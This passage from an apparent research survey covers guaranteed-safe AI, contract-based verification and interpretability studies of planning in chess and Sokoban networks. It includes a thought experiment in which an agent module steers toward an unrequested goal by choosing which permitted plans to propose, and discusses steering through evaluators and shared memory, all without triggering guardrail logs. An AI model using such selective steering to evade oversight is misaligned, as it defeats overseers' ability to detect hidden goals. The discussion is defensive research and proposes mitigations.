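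In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) extend the approach to AI systems in general. Their proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification, or gives a sound bound on the probability that it fails to. The AI system itself need not be interpretable. They argue that testing cannot replace such a proof, because testers may miss serious failures.

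"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks the options for world models, specifications and verifiers by how much safety they would provide. For world models, the scale runs from having none (level 0), through a trained black-box simulator (level 1) and causal models that human experts have fully audited (level 3), to specifications that hold in every possible world (level 5). The learned world model in LeCun's architecture would be at level 1, as would the Predictor in MAP. For specifications, level 3 covers handwritten rules about limited properties, and the highest level would include everything people might want in any context. Verifiers give strong guarantees only from level 8 of 10, where the developers know how much of the system's possible behaviour they have not yet covered.

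The accuracy of the world model limits the guarantee, and Dalrymple and colleagues show how to account for the model's errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, this bound is about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. As with LeCun's guardrails, the error rate has to hold for the plans that the system selects, not just for random ones.

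One objection is that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that if an AI system could reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, that would show that accurate models are possible. This reply is only partly convincing, because it shows only that a network could contain such a model. Verification requires a model that people can trust, and extracting one from the network may be the harder problem. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes learning predictive models together with symbolic versions that a verifier can analyse, but describes this as a vision for future agents. Dalrymple and colleagues' near-term examples are much narrower, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

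*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, by Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, places the GRACE architecture within this research programme. The architecture illustrates what such a guarantee leaves to the AI system. A moral module uses explicit logic to decide which types of action are permissible, and a guard blocks everything else. The agent inside can be of almost any design. If a therapy assistant has to assess a patient's risk of self-harm, the moral module specifies that type of action and the agent chooses the words. Many different conversations would count as assessing the risk, and the architecture does not require the agent to choose among them for the patient's sake.

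### Proving a system safe from its parts

Engineers often prove that a large system is safe by proving something smaller about each part, a method known as assume-guarantee reasoning. Each part has a contract consisting of assumptions A about its surroundings and guarantees G about its behaviour. *Pacti* (2023), which presents a tool for working with such contracts, defines a component M as the set of behaviours that people can witness from it. M implements the contract if

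M ∥ E ⊨ G for every environment E that satisfies A,

where M ∥ E means that the two run together and ⊨ means "satisfies". According to *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026), a system whose components all meet their contracts satisfies the composition of those contracts, which guarantees everything that the individual contracts do. The composition has assumptions of its own, and these must hold too.

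A delivery robot might have a planner, an obstacle sensor and brakes, each with its own contract. The planner must never command a speed above 1 metre per second. The sensor must signal the brakes whenever an obstacle is within 1 metre. When signalled, the brakes must stop the robot within half a metre, assuming its speed is at most 1 metre per second. If all three meet their contracts, the robot never drives into a stationary obstacle, because it always stops at least half a metre away.

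Even if the planner is a large neural network, a line of code that caps its speed command is enough to make it meet its contract. A sensor network that recognises obstacles is harder to verify, because there is no exact definition of an obstacle to check it against. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that many AI components lack formal specifications. One response is to write the specification for the whole system, where "do not hit anything" may be easier to define, and then work out what each component has to contribute.

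The main benefit of the method is that it separates a component's contract from its internal workings. *Specifying and Analyzing Networked and Layered Control Systems Operating on Multiple Clocks* (2024) compares contracts to component datasheets, which let an engineer use a part without knowing how its manufacturer built it. Qin and colleagues describe a similar separation in AEROS, whose runtime can validate and register a skill package "without inspecting its internal logic".

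A contract on a module's outputs does not show how the module computed them. If a component is defined by its observable behaviour, a planner that follows fixed rules and one that internally searches ten streets ahead are the same component whenever they send the same commands. Two planners that send different commands can also both meet the contract. For example, if the contract only sets a speed limit, a robot may take any route as long as it stays below that limit, however its planner chose the route.

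### A thousand permitted plans

A made-up example shows how much this freedom can matter. Suppose that 1,000 plans for a task pass every guardrail and that 10 of them also serve a goal the user did not ask for. One module proposes eight plans, and the scaffold picks one at random. If the module draws its eight proposals at random from the 1,000, the chance that the agent carries out one of the 10 is 1%. If the module proposes only plans from the 10, the chance is 100%. The agent breaks no guardrail in either case, so a log of guardrail violations would be empty in both.

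The guarantee holds in both cases, but it limits only which plans the agent may carry out, not how often it carries out each permitted one. The module doesn't need to deceive anyone about a plan's contents, because all eight proposals can be accurate, readable and permitted. An external search can correct a network's poor suggestion only if the search also considers a better one.

Several changes would narrow the gap:

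- **Proposals from elsewhere.** If four of the eight plans come from a source that draws them at random, the chance falls from 100% to 50.5%.
- **Tighter rules.** Suppose that a rule against actions the user did not request excludes 8 of the 10 plans. If the scaffold also requires eight different proposals, at most two of them can serve the other end, and the chance falls to 25%.
- **Proposals by ordinary code.** In MAP's puzzle, no position has more than three legal moves. A few lines of code could list them all, and the Actor could then no longer leave any out.
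- **Independent scoring.** A separate evaluator would help if the 10 plans were worse than the others at the user's task. If they were equally good, scores for the task would not distinguish them.

Nikolaou and colleagues have built a version of the tighter rules. Their extension of CaMeL translates the plan into a diagram of every path that the program could take. Before any tool runs, a model checker tests all these paths against rules about the whole plan. One rule requires an agent investigating a security alert to get human approval before it cuts a computer off from the network. Another requires the agent to eventually resolve or pass on any ticket it opens. In a test, the checker caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The comparison favours the checker, since Nikolaou and colleagues chose most of the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express.

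They also turn the user's request into rules, because a plan can satisfy every security policy and still not do what the user asked. A language model proposes requirements from a fixed list of types, such as "only these side effects may occur", and ordinary code translates them into logic. These rules help against plans with unrequested steps, but they cannot distinguish two plans with the same permitted steps if one books a hall that suits another of the planner's goals. The method also requires people to trust another language model's reading of the request.

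### Other routes from a module to the agent's behaviour

A hidden preference could affect what the agent does through modules other than the one that proposes plans. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews how errors in observations, memory, predictions, evaluation and execution can lead to unsafe decisions. A module's selective choices could lead to unsafe decisions in the same ways, even if each output met its contract.

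A world model could influence the agent's choice of plan as much as the proposing module does. If it wrongly predicted that 990 of 1,000 proposed plans would break a guardrail, the agent would reject them and be left with the other 10. Comparing predictions with outcomes would not expose the error, because the agent never carries out the rejected plans. Developers would have to try some of those plans in a separate simulator, or compare the predictions with those of an independently built world model.

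The more plans the evaluator sees, the more influence it has and the less the proposing module has. If the eight proposals are random, there is about an 8% chance that they include at least one of the 10, which an evaluator that always prefers such plans could then select. If it scored all 1,000 plans, it could select one of the 10 every time. In MAP's puzzle, code could replace the evaluator as well, because three numbers in three lists have only 27 legal arrangements and a program can compute the exact distance from each to the goal. There is no similar calculation for the quality of a research plan or a party.

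An executor works out the details that the plan leaves open. If the plan says to ask some venues for prices and book one, the executor may choose the venues, the wording of the emails and the date. CaMeL reduces this freedom by making the interpreter ordinary code, but the quarantined model still supplies values such as Bob's address. A proof about the plan does not cover such values, as an earlier system, f-secure, shows. *SPA* reports that f-secure's designers proved that untrusted results cannot influence later planning steps. But f-secure does not check every argument of every tool call, so untrusted data can still affect how the executor carries out a step. More specific plans and checks on arguments both limit this influence, but they also make the system less flexible.

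Shared memory lets a module influence decisions that it takes no part in. An executor could record one venue as unreliable, and the planner would then avoid that venue in later tasks. Even if the note were true, the executor could steer the planner by selecting which facts to record. Developers can limit this by recording which module wrote each entry, restricting what each module may read, and clearing the memory between tasks. In the language built by Garby and colleagues, a program can split off a temporary conversation and discard it, or clear the history altogether. Keeping memory had a drawback in their system, because once untrusted data had entered an agent's context, everything the agent produced from that context was also labelled untrusted. They therefore had the agent rehearse its programs in an artificial world before it saw any real data.

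## Look-ahead inside a chess engine's policy network

Chess lets researchers test a module for hidden planning, because many positions have a single best line of play that they can look for inside a network. The engine Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a modular agent whose explicit planner is an external search that calls a neural network. Leela is the strongest chess engine built around a neural network, so its planner is very capable. This makes its network a good place to test whether a capable planner is enough to keep planning out of an agent's other modules.

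### A tree search and a network with two heads

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe the engine in detail. Its network passes a chess position through 15 layers, and separate output stages, called heads, read the result. The policy head gives each legal move a probability. The value head estimates the chances that the player to move will win, draw or lose. (A smaller head estimates how long the game will last.)

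In MAP's terms, the policy head is the Actor and the value head is the Evaluator. But Leela's scaffold handles more of the task than MAP's does. Ordinary code discards illegal moves, so the engine can't play one. Code also computes the position that follows each move, so the engine doesn't rely on a learned world model that could get it wrong. Finally, code scores checkmates and drawn endings exactly, without using the network.

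The search is a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree one position at a time. Each round starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that the network has not yet evaluated. The network runs once on that position, and the scaffold subtracts the probability of a loss from the probability of a win. It then averages the result into the value of every move on the path, flipping the sign at each step because what is good for one player is bad for the other. When the budget runs out, the engine plays the move with the most visits.

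At a position s in the tree, the search follows the move a with the highest score

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Here Q(s, a) is the move's average value so far, P(s, a) is the probability that the policy head gave it, and N(s, a) is the number of times the search has visited it. The sum runs over all legal moves b, and c is a weight that grows slowly with the number of visits. Q is higher for moves that have turned out well, while the other term is higher for moves that have a high probability from the policy head and that the search has seldom tried.

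A made-up example shows how much the policy's probabilities matter. Suppose that a player has two legal moves, a quiet one with a steady value of 0.10 and a sacrifice that wins. The policy head gives the sacrifice 2%. The search has tried it once and got a value of 0, because the win was not yet visible. With c fixed at 2, the scores after 100 visits are:

- quiet move: 0.10 + 2 × 0.98 × 10/100 ≈ 0.30
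- sacrifice: 0 + 2 × 0.02 × 10/2 = 0.20

The search therefore stays with the quiet move and returns to the sacrifice only after 162 visits. Suppose it then finds the win, and every further visit to the sacrifice gives a value of 0.9. The sacrifice now has the higher score every time, but the quiet move already has many more visits, so the sacrifice becomes the most visited move only after 323 visits in total. If the policy head had given the sacrifice 10%, 45 visits would have been enough.

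The policy head can't remove a legal move from the search. Every legal move gets some probability above zero, and a move's score keeps rising while the search visits other moves. This makes Leela safer in one respect than a scaffold that receives only the eight plans a module proposes. But the policy head can make the search take much longer to find a move. If it gave the sacrifice 0.1%, the search would make about 13,700 visits before trying it again.

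### The follow-up move inside the network

The network has no obvious need to look ahead, since it could judge positions by rules of thumb and leave the calculation to the search around it. But it is trained to match the results of searches, which is easier for a network that can do some of the calculation itself.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested this by studying the policy network alone, with no search and one forward pass per position. The network is still a strong player. A bot that used a slightly smaller version, also without search, reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far better than most amateurs.

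The network processes each of the 64 squares much as a language model processes a token, so every square has its own activation after every layer. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network stores information about a move in the activation of the square where the piece lands. If so, they could look there for information about a future move.

To find positions where rules of thumb would fail, "Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" starts with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best line. It removes the puzzles that a much smaller network could solve. It also removes those that Leela got wrong, since a network that misses the solution may not represent it at all. About 22,500 puzzles remain. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The knight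 move makes no sense without the rook move that follows.

For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues made a corrupted copy by adding, removing or moving one piece. They chose changes that ruined the winning move for Leela but hardly affected the small network's output, so that simple heuristics would not detect the difference. Then they patched activations from the corrupted run into the normal run, one square and one layer at a time.

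In the early layers, the square they had changed mattered most, and in the last layers it was the landing square of the first move, where the network reads off its answer. Around layer 10, patching the landing square of the follow-up move lowered the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, which is enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. (The log odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p).) The largest effect from patching any unrelated square in each puzzle averaged only 0.55. The information stored about h4 therefore affects whether the network plays the knight to g6, which makes this look-ahead and not just prediction.

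Jenner and colleagues also found a component that carries some of this information. Leela's network has 360 attention heads, which pass information between squares. One of them, L12H12, often carries information from the follow-up's landing square back to the first move's landing square. It uses a table of 4,096 weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. When they set the single weight linking these two squares to zero, the log odds of the winning move fell by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had much less effect.

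Other heads seem to compute the consequences of a future move. Jenner and colleagues counted 22 heads that mostly link squares a knight's move apart, 27 that do the same for bishops and 29 for rooks. They blocked the information leaving the follow-up move's landing square, but only through the heads for the piece that moved, such as the rook heads for a rook move. In longer lines, where the follow-up still had consequences to compute, this lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

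Finally, they trained a probe to predict the landing square of the follow-up, two turns ahead, from the network's activations and the landing square of the first move. It was right in 92% of test puzzles. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random parameters, so its accuracy depended on what the trained network had learned. The test puzzles all had a forced line that Leela solves. Accuracy would be lower in positions with several sensible continuations, because they have no single correct follow-up.

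In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects are generally much weaker in the rest. Jenner and colleagues can't say exactly how the network looks ahead. They also followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they did not test whether the network compares several lines.

Even with these limits, the experiments show that giving Leela an explicit planner did not prevent its network from planning too. The designers gave the engine a search to work out what moves lead to, but the network does some of this before the search begins. Reading the search tree would not reveal this, because the tree records the high probability that the policy head gave the knight move, but not that a rook on h4 was part of the reason.

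### Longer lines and alternatives

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to lines of five and seven moves, counting both players' moves, so the seventh is the player's own fourth. The landing square of the fifth move noticeably affected the network's choice in most groups of puzzles. For the seventh, the effect was small, and a probe did only slightly better on the trained network than on a random one. Cruz concludes that the network considers up to seven moves, but seven looks more like the limit of what these methods can detect than a depth to which the network reliably calculates.

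L12H12 responded to similar patterns of landing squares in moves one to three and later in the line, which suggests that the network reuses one fairly general mechanism at several depths. L12H12 mattered more in puzzles that ended in checkmate, while a neighbouring head, L12H17, mattered more in the others.

Cruz also studied how the network handles alternative lines of play, which bears more directly on whether it searches. The test used puzzles where the network gave at least 30% probability to each of two first moves, each with a clear reply and follow-up. Only 609 of more than four million puzzles met all the conditions. When Cruz corrupted the landing square of the follow-up in one line, the first move of the other line often became more likely.

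So the network represents both lines, and its computation about a later move in one of them affects which line it chooses. This goes further than the evidence from Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, whose language models retained alternatives but may never have compared them. It is still far from a tree search. The effects were modest, some groups had only a few dozen puzzles, and all the lines were three moves long. Cruz also acknowledges that the experiments cannot separate true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A network might have learned what a sound sacrifice looks like, including the square where the follow-up usually lands, without working through the moves one by one. Either way, a later move affects the present choice without leaving a readable record.

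In this work, L12H12 carried information about the best line even in puzzles where the network ultimately ranked a different move higher. This bears on whether the look-ahead decides what the network plays.

### Solutions that the last layer overrides

Sandmann and colleagues studied such cases on a large scale. They adapted the logit lens to show which move the network would play if it stopped after a given layer, by setting the contributions of all later layers to zero and passing what was left to the policy head. The moves get better with depth. In a tournament between these cut-off versions, the one with no layers was rated 351, the one that stopped a layer before the end was rated 1670, and the full network was rated 2268.

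The network's top move can change several times between layers before it settles on the solution. In one puzzle that the network solves with a knight sacrifice, the early layers favoured greedy captures, layers 9 and 10 favoured a queen check that loses the queen, and layer 12 favoured a quiet rook move. The knight sacrifice led at layer 6, lost the lead twice and finished with a probability of 87.5%.

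In other puzzles, the right move leads in some middle layer, then loses its lead and never regains it. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. They selected difficult positions much as Jenner and colleagues had, but also required the full network to find the rest of the winning line once given the first move. This gave them 8,648 forgotten puzzles and, for comparison, 23,601 solved ones. In 45.6% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line ends in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two. The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead of the right one.

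The obvious objection is that a correct move may lead in a middle layer by luck. With 15 readings per puzzle, some will be right for no good reason. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles:

| Test | Result on forgotten puzzles |
|---|---|
| Patching the follow-up's landing square | Same pattern across layers as in solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects |
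| Cutting the one weight in L12H12 | Larger effect than cutting the other 4,095 weights in 61.6% of puzzles |
| Probing for the follow-up | Up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles |

At least part of the gap between 79% and 90% may come from the puzzles rather than from weaker look-ahead in the network, because probes trained on a random network also did worse on the forgotten puzzles.

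These tests show that look-ahead is present, but not that it produced the solution. To test that, Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the right move was still leading one layer before the end. Cutting the weight in L12H12 made the right move lose its lead in 29.9% of them, while cutting all the other weights in that head did so in 9.8%. Cutting both the L12H12 weight and the corresponding weight in a second head, L13H3, raised the figure to 44.4%. They reasonably describe these rates as lower bounds, because the information can take other routes. Still, for the other half or so of these puzzles, nobody has shown that the right move in the middle layers depended on look-ahead rather than some simpler cue.

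Their explanation for the override is that the last layers favour safe play. ("Safety" here means the safety of one's king and pieces.) To measure this, they borrowed handwritten measures of a position from Stockfish 8, an older chess engine, covering things like king safety and threats. For a measure c and a position s, they computed

Δc_ℓ = Σ_m π_ℓ(m) · [c(s_m) − c(s)],

where π_ℓ(m) is the probability of move m if the network stops after layer ℓ, and s_m is the position after that move. This is the average change in c that the layer's choice of moves would bring about. Early and middle layers favoured moves that threaten the opponent, while the late layers put increasing weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

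They then steered the network against this preference. They used 10,000 positions from general play to find the direction in its activations that makes it give more weight to the opponent's threats, and subtracted that direction on every square just before the last layer. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 mixed puzzles, it solved 519 it had missed before and failed 129 it had solved, which raised its score from 88.6% to about 92.5%. Random directions had much less effect.

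This is good evidence that caution in the last layers is a large part of the problem. But I would not read the 71.7% as the share of puzzles where steering uncovered a hidden solution.

The same steering also solved 34.4% of the mixed puzzles whose solution had not ranked first at any layer, so some of the gain probably comes from a general push towards attacking moves, which are often the answer in puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues tested a simpler version of this explanation, that the steering just favours captures, checks and sacrifices. It explained part of the effect, but three of their four safety measures worked better than it would predict.

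They found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks too, but did the patching, cutting and steering on only one network. They also don't know how the last layer implements its caution. The look-ahead mechanism was correctly identified, but it did not determine which move the network would play, which is a problem for anyone hoping to certify a module from its internal mechanisms.

### What it costs the search to recover the move

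The first sign that the rest of the engine could correct the mistake comes from the value head. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, it rates the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move that the policy head prefers. The two heads share all 15 layers, but the policy head chooses a move from the original position, while these ratings are for the positions that follow. The value head's average estimate of the player's winning chance rises from 21.6% before the move to 75.6% after the correct one. The network produces the higher estimate once ordinary code has made the move and run the network again on the new position, as the search does.

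The 97.0% comes from comparing only two moves, so it does not show that the value head would pick the right move from all the legal ones. To test the whole engine, Sandmann and colleagues ran it with different search budgets. They also ran an otherwise identical engine that took its move probabilities from one layer before the end. The table gives the share of forgotten puzzles in which each engine played the correct first move.

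| Search budget (positions) | Unmodified engine | Probabilities from one layer earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

When limited to searching one position, the engine plays the policy head's top-ranked move, so the unmodified engine scores zero by definition. With more search, it solves nearly all the puzzles. The explicit planner can therefore correct the module, but the last layer increases the amount of search this takes. The unmodified engine needed 32 positions to do about as well as the modified one did with eight.

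But removing the last layer's influence would be a poor remedy. On the solved puzzles, the modified engine found the right move only 76.7% of the time with a budget of one position, and needed eight to reach 98.6%. The last layer hides some winning sacrifices, but it probably also prevents many bad ones.

Sandmann and colleagues also tested whether the training objective caused the forgetting. On each forgotten puzzle, they ran the kind of search that generates Leela's training data, and on average 93.1% of the search's visits went to the correct move. If these positions had come up in training, the policy head would have learned to play the solution. The positions most likely never came up, and the network applied a heuristic that works in ordinary games.

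That search failed to favour the correct move in 49 of the 8,648 puzzles. In most of these, the value head rated the position after the correct move as losing, so the search rarely visited it. A search can correct for a bad suggestion if the evaluation is sound, but much less easily when the evaluation is also wrong.

Leela's search also has advantages that most agents lack, because it can list every legal move, predict each result exactly and recognise checkmate. MAP's search considers only the two moves that the Actor names, so if the Actor drops a good move at the last layer, searching from that position cannot recover it. Sandmann and colleagues see a similar problem in training language models to reason. Developers sample whole chains of thought and reward those that end in a correct answer, so they rarely reward a solution that the model rarely writes down, even if its middle layers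 have worked it out well.

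## Planning in a Sokoban network built without a planner

Leela's designers trained its network to match the results of an explicit search, which encouraged it to learn look-ahead. The designers of a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban gave it no search to imitate, no planner and no model of the game, and trained it only on its score. It still learned to form plans, which researchers can now read, edit and partly explain.

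### Why Sokoban requires planning

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse. The player moves one square at a time and pushes a box by stepping onto its square. The player can't pull boxes, so some pushes are impossible to undo. The standard test levels have four boxes and four targets in an area of eight by eight squares.

A made-up level with one box shows how little it takes to go wrong:

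```
     A  B  C  D  E
1    @  .  #  #  #
2    .  $  .  .  #
3    .  .  #  #  #
4    .  .  .  .  T
```

Here @ is the player, $ the box, T the target and # a wall, and more walls surround the board. Pushing the box right from B2 brings it closer to the target but traps it in a dead end, because the player could push it back only from D2 and the box blocks the way there. A player that only reduced the distance to the target would lose on the second move. The solution is to push the box down twice, walk around to its left side and push it right three times.

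In a Sokoban level with four boxes, a push that is right for one box can block another. Rules of thumb therefore often fail, and researchers have long used the game to test planning.

### A network trained only by reward

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, call their network a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Its internal state has the same layout as the board, so every square has its own activations. Each layer is convolutional, so it updates a square's activations from those of the square and its immediate neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board. The layers are also recurrent, so they carry activations from one move to the next.

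The most studied version, DRC(3,3), has three of these layers and runs all three of them three times before each move. Each run is called a tick. If i_t is the encoded picture of the board at move t, and s_t is the state of the three layers after that move's ticks, then

s_t = f(f(f(s_{t−1}, i_t), i_t), i_t),

where f is one tick. This gives the network nine layers of computation in a row for each move, and it can continue an unfinished computation during the next move. A final stage converts the state into a probability for each of the four directions and an estimate of future reward.

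During training, the network received 10 points for solving a level, 1 point for each box it pushed onto a target and −1 for each box it pushed off one, with a small penalty for every move. It was trained by model-free reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from reward without a separate model that predicts what its actions will do. No part of the DRC was designed to list possible moves or predict the next position, and it runs without an external search algorithm.

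After a billion steps of training, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of new levels at the easiest of three difficulties. Guez and colleagues also trained three networks whose structure imitates a planning algorithm, and these solved 84%, 57% and 56%. The best of these three had solved 90% in its designers' own report, under somewhat different training. A network therefore did not need a planner's structure to play well, and that structure did not help in this comparison.

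Guez and colleagues argue that the DRC plans because it behaves as a planner should. It copes with unfamiliar situations, and its success rate fell by only 3.5% when they tested it on levels with seven boxes instead of four. It also learns from little data and plays better with more time to compute. When they made the player stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, the network solved about 5% more levels of medium difficulty, although it received no new information during those steps.

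External search still solved more of the hardest levels. A tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94% of them in ten hours, while a larger DRC solved 80% in under 48 minutes.

This evidence is only behavioural. Elaborate rules of thumb might also generalise well and improve with extra computation, so researchers had to look inside the network to find out whether it contained a plan.

### Reading the plan from the activations

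In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) set three conditions for planning. A network must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. To look for plans, they trained two kinds of probe on a DRC(3,3). For each square, one predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and the other predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either could also predict that this would never happen.

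Each probe used only the 32 activations that one layer stored for one square. Bush and colleagues scored the probes with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights rare and common answers equally. The equal weighting matters because "never" is the right answer for most squares. *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, a blog post about the work, reports scores above 0.8 for the player's moves and above 0.86 for the boxes. Probes given the board instead of the activations scored only 0.2 and 0.25, so the network had done most of the computation needed to predict its own future moves.

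The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes develop gradually. Bush and colleagues held the player still for five steps in each of 1,000 levels, which gave the network 15 extra ticks, and the decoded plan matched the player's later actions steadily better over that time. Some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, often several at once. This resembles a parallel version of bidirectional search, an algorithm that works from both the start and the goal until the two paths meet.

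The network also revises its plans. In one level, it first planned to push a box along the shortest route, which followed a corridor and then went up to a target. This route was impossible because the box would have blocked the player from getting underneath it to push it up. The network then replaced the plan with a longer one. In another level, it first planned to push two boxes to the same target, then sent one elsewhere.

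These examples are the main evidence that the network evaluates its plans, and they are weaker evidence than the probe scores. The plans in them improve, but the arrows don't show whether the network predicted a bad outcome or followed a cue in the layout.

### Changing the plan to change the moves

Bush and colleagues then tested whether the decoded plans affect behaviour. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the network normally takes the short one. They edited the activations using the directions the probes had learned, adding the direction for "never" on the short route and the direction for the required move at the start of the long route. An edit counted as a success if the player solved the level by the long route.

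| Layer edited | Player's route changed | Same edit with random directions | Box's route changed | Same edit with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The plan in the activations therefore helps decide what the player does, but the test levels were simple and hand-made. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used difficult standard levels and changed the planned direction at a single square. Edits to the plan for a box changed its movement as intended in 49.3% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when they counted an edit as successful if any of the three other directions worked without creating an obvious dead end. For the player's own steps, the figures were only 7.1% and 20.7%.

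The low figures for the player's steps seem to conflict with the table because they come from a different test. Bush and colleagues edited a whole route at every step, in levels where the player had a real choice of path. In ordinary play, the player's steps mostly follow from where the boxes have to go, so the plan for the boxes matters more. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped forcing a poor plan on the network, it usually found a better one and followed it, so editing a plan once is not a reliable way to control the network.

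Bush and colleagues also studied when the plans appear in training. They saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The copies with more accurate plans also gained more from five extra steps of thinking time, as would be expected if the network uses that time to improve its plan. But many abilities improve together during training, so this correlation is weaker evidence than the edits.

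### Walking in circles before the first push

Early in a level, the player sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box and returns to where it started. Each step lowers the score and the board is unchanged, but Taufeeque and colleagues argue that training produced this habit because it gives the network more ticks to complete its plan before an irreversible push.

Most of the 13,702 cycles recorded on medium levels began in the first five steps. On hard levels, the plan for the boxes was worse at the start of a cycle (an F1 score of 51%) than at the same point in levels without a cycle (68%). The plan improved faster during cycles, by 0.96 points per step compared with 0.60 outside them.

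Waiting can also replace walking in cycles. Forcing the network to wait six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped the player just before a cycle and made it wait for the same number of steps, it then followed the path it would have taken anyway for at least 30 moves in at least 60% of levels. They also retrained the network with an option to stand still at a reduced penalty. The smaller they made the penalty, the more the network stood still instead of circling, while the total time it spent standing still and circling hardly changed.

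Taufeeque and colleagues call most of the cycles deliberate. The evidence supports this if "deliberate" means that training favoured cycles because they give the network more time to compute. It does not show that the network keeps track of its own behaviour. A probe trained to detect whether the player was in a cycle did poorly, with an F1 score of 31%.

The benefit of waiting is clearest in levels that the network solves only with extra time. Without the extra time, the network pushes the first box onto a target about four steps too early, which often blocks another box. With it, an observer who saw only the moves would see a few seemingly wasted steps and then a sensible solution, but not the plan that formed during those steps.

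### How the plan grows, stops and changes

Probes show what a plan contains, but not how the network builds it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the building process from the network's weights. Each of the three layers stores 32 numbers for every square in its main output. The first number from every square forms one map of the board, the second forms another, and so on. These maps are called channels, and the three layers have 96 in total.

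Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels by eye and found that 59, which they call path channels, hold parts of the plan. For example, one is active on the squares from which a box will be pushed down. When they erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, the network's success rate on medium levels fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

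Some channels hold moves for about the next ten steps, and others hold moves further ahead. The network needs both when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. It stores the later push in a long-term channel and transfers it to a short-term one after the earlier push is done.

The plan grows through kernels, the small grids of weights a layer uses to compute one channel from another. A forward kernel for the "right" channel copies activation one square to the right, and a backward kernel copies it one square to the left. Turning kernels pass activation to the channel for a different direction. They are weaker than the straight ones, so plans tend to turn only when they can't go straight. Together, these weights encode where a box ends up after each push, which is part of the world model that nobody built in.

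On the small board above, a simplified version of the process would go like this:

1. **Start.** Kernels that read the board activate "right" and "down" on the box's square, B2. They also activate "right" on D4, because a box pushed right from there lands on the target.
2. **Extend.** Forward kernels spread "right" from B2 to C2 and D2, and "down" from B2 to B3. Backward kernels spread "right" from D4 to C4 and B4. A turning kernel adds "down" on B3, since a push down from B3 takes the box to B4. The route from the box has now met the route from the target.
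3. **Block.** The wall at E2 produces a negative value in the "right" channel. Backward kernels carry this value back along the dead end through D2 and C2 to B2, and cancel the plan there.
4. **Revise.** On B2, "right" and "down" suppress each other, and the stronger one wins. Even if "right" was ahead at first, it now weakens and "down" takes over.

The finished plan is "down" on B2 and B3, then "right" on B4, C4 and D4. Other channels turn this plan into a path for the player, including the walk around the box to A4, and select the next move. The real network spreads each of these operations over several channels and layers, so the steps overlap more than they do in the list.

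Taufeeque and colleagues tested the blocking step on a real level of 20 by 20 squares, where the network explored a dead end and then backed out of it. When they made the negative values at the wall positive, the network planned a route through the wall. They made similar edits at points in 512 levels where part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. The edits prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels, but only 48.9% in short-term ones, where negative values also have other uses. To test the last step, they took a level with two equally good routes and removed the kernels through which the directions suppress each other. The network then kept both plans active.

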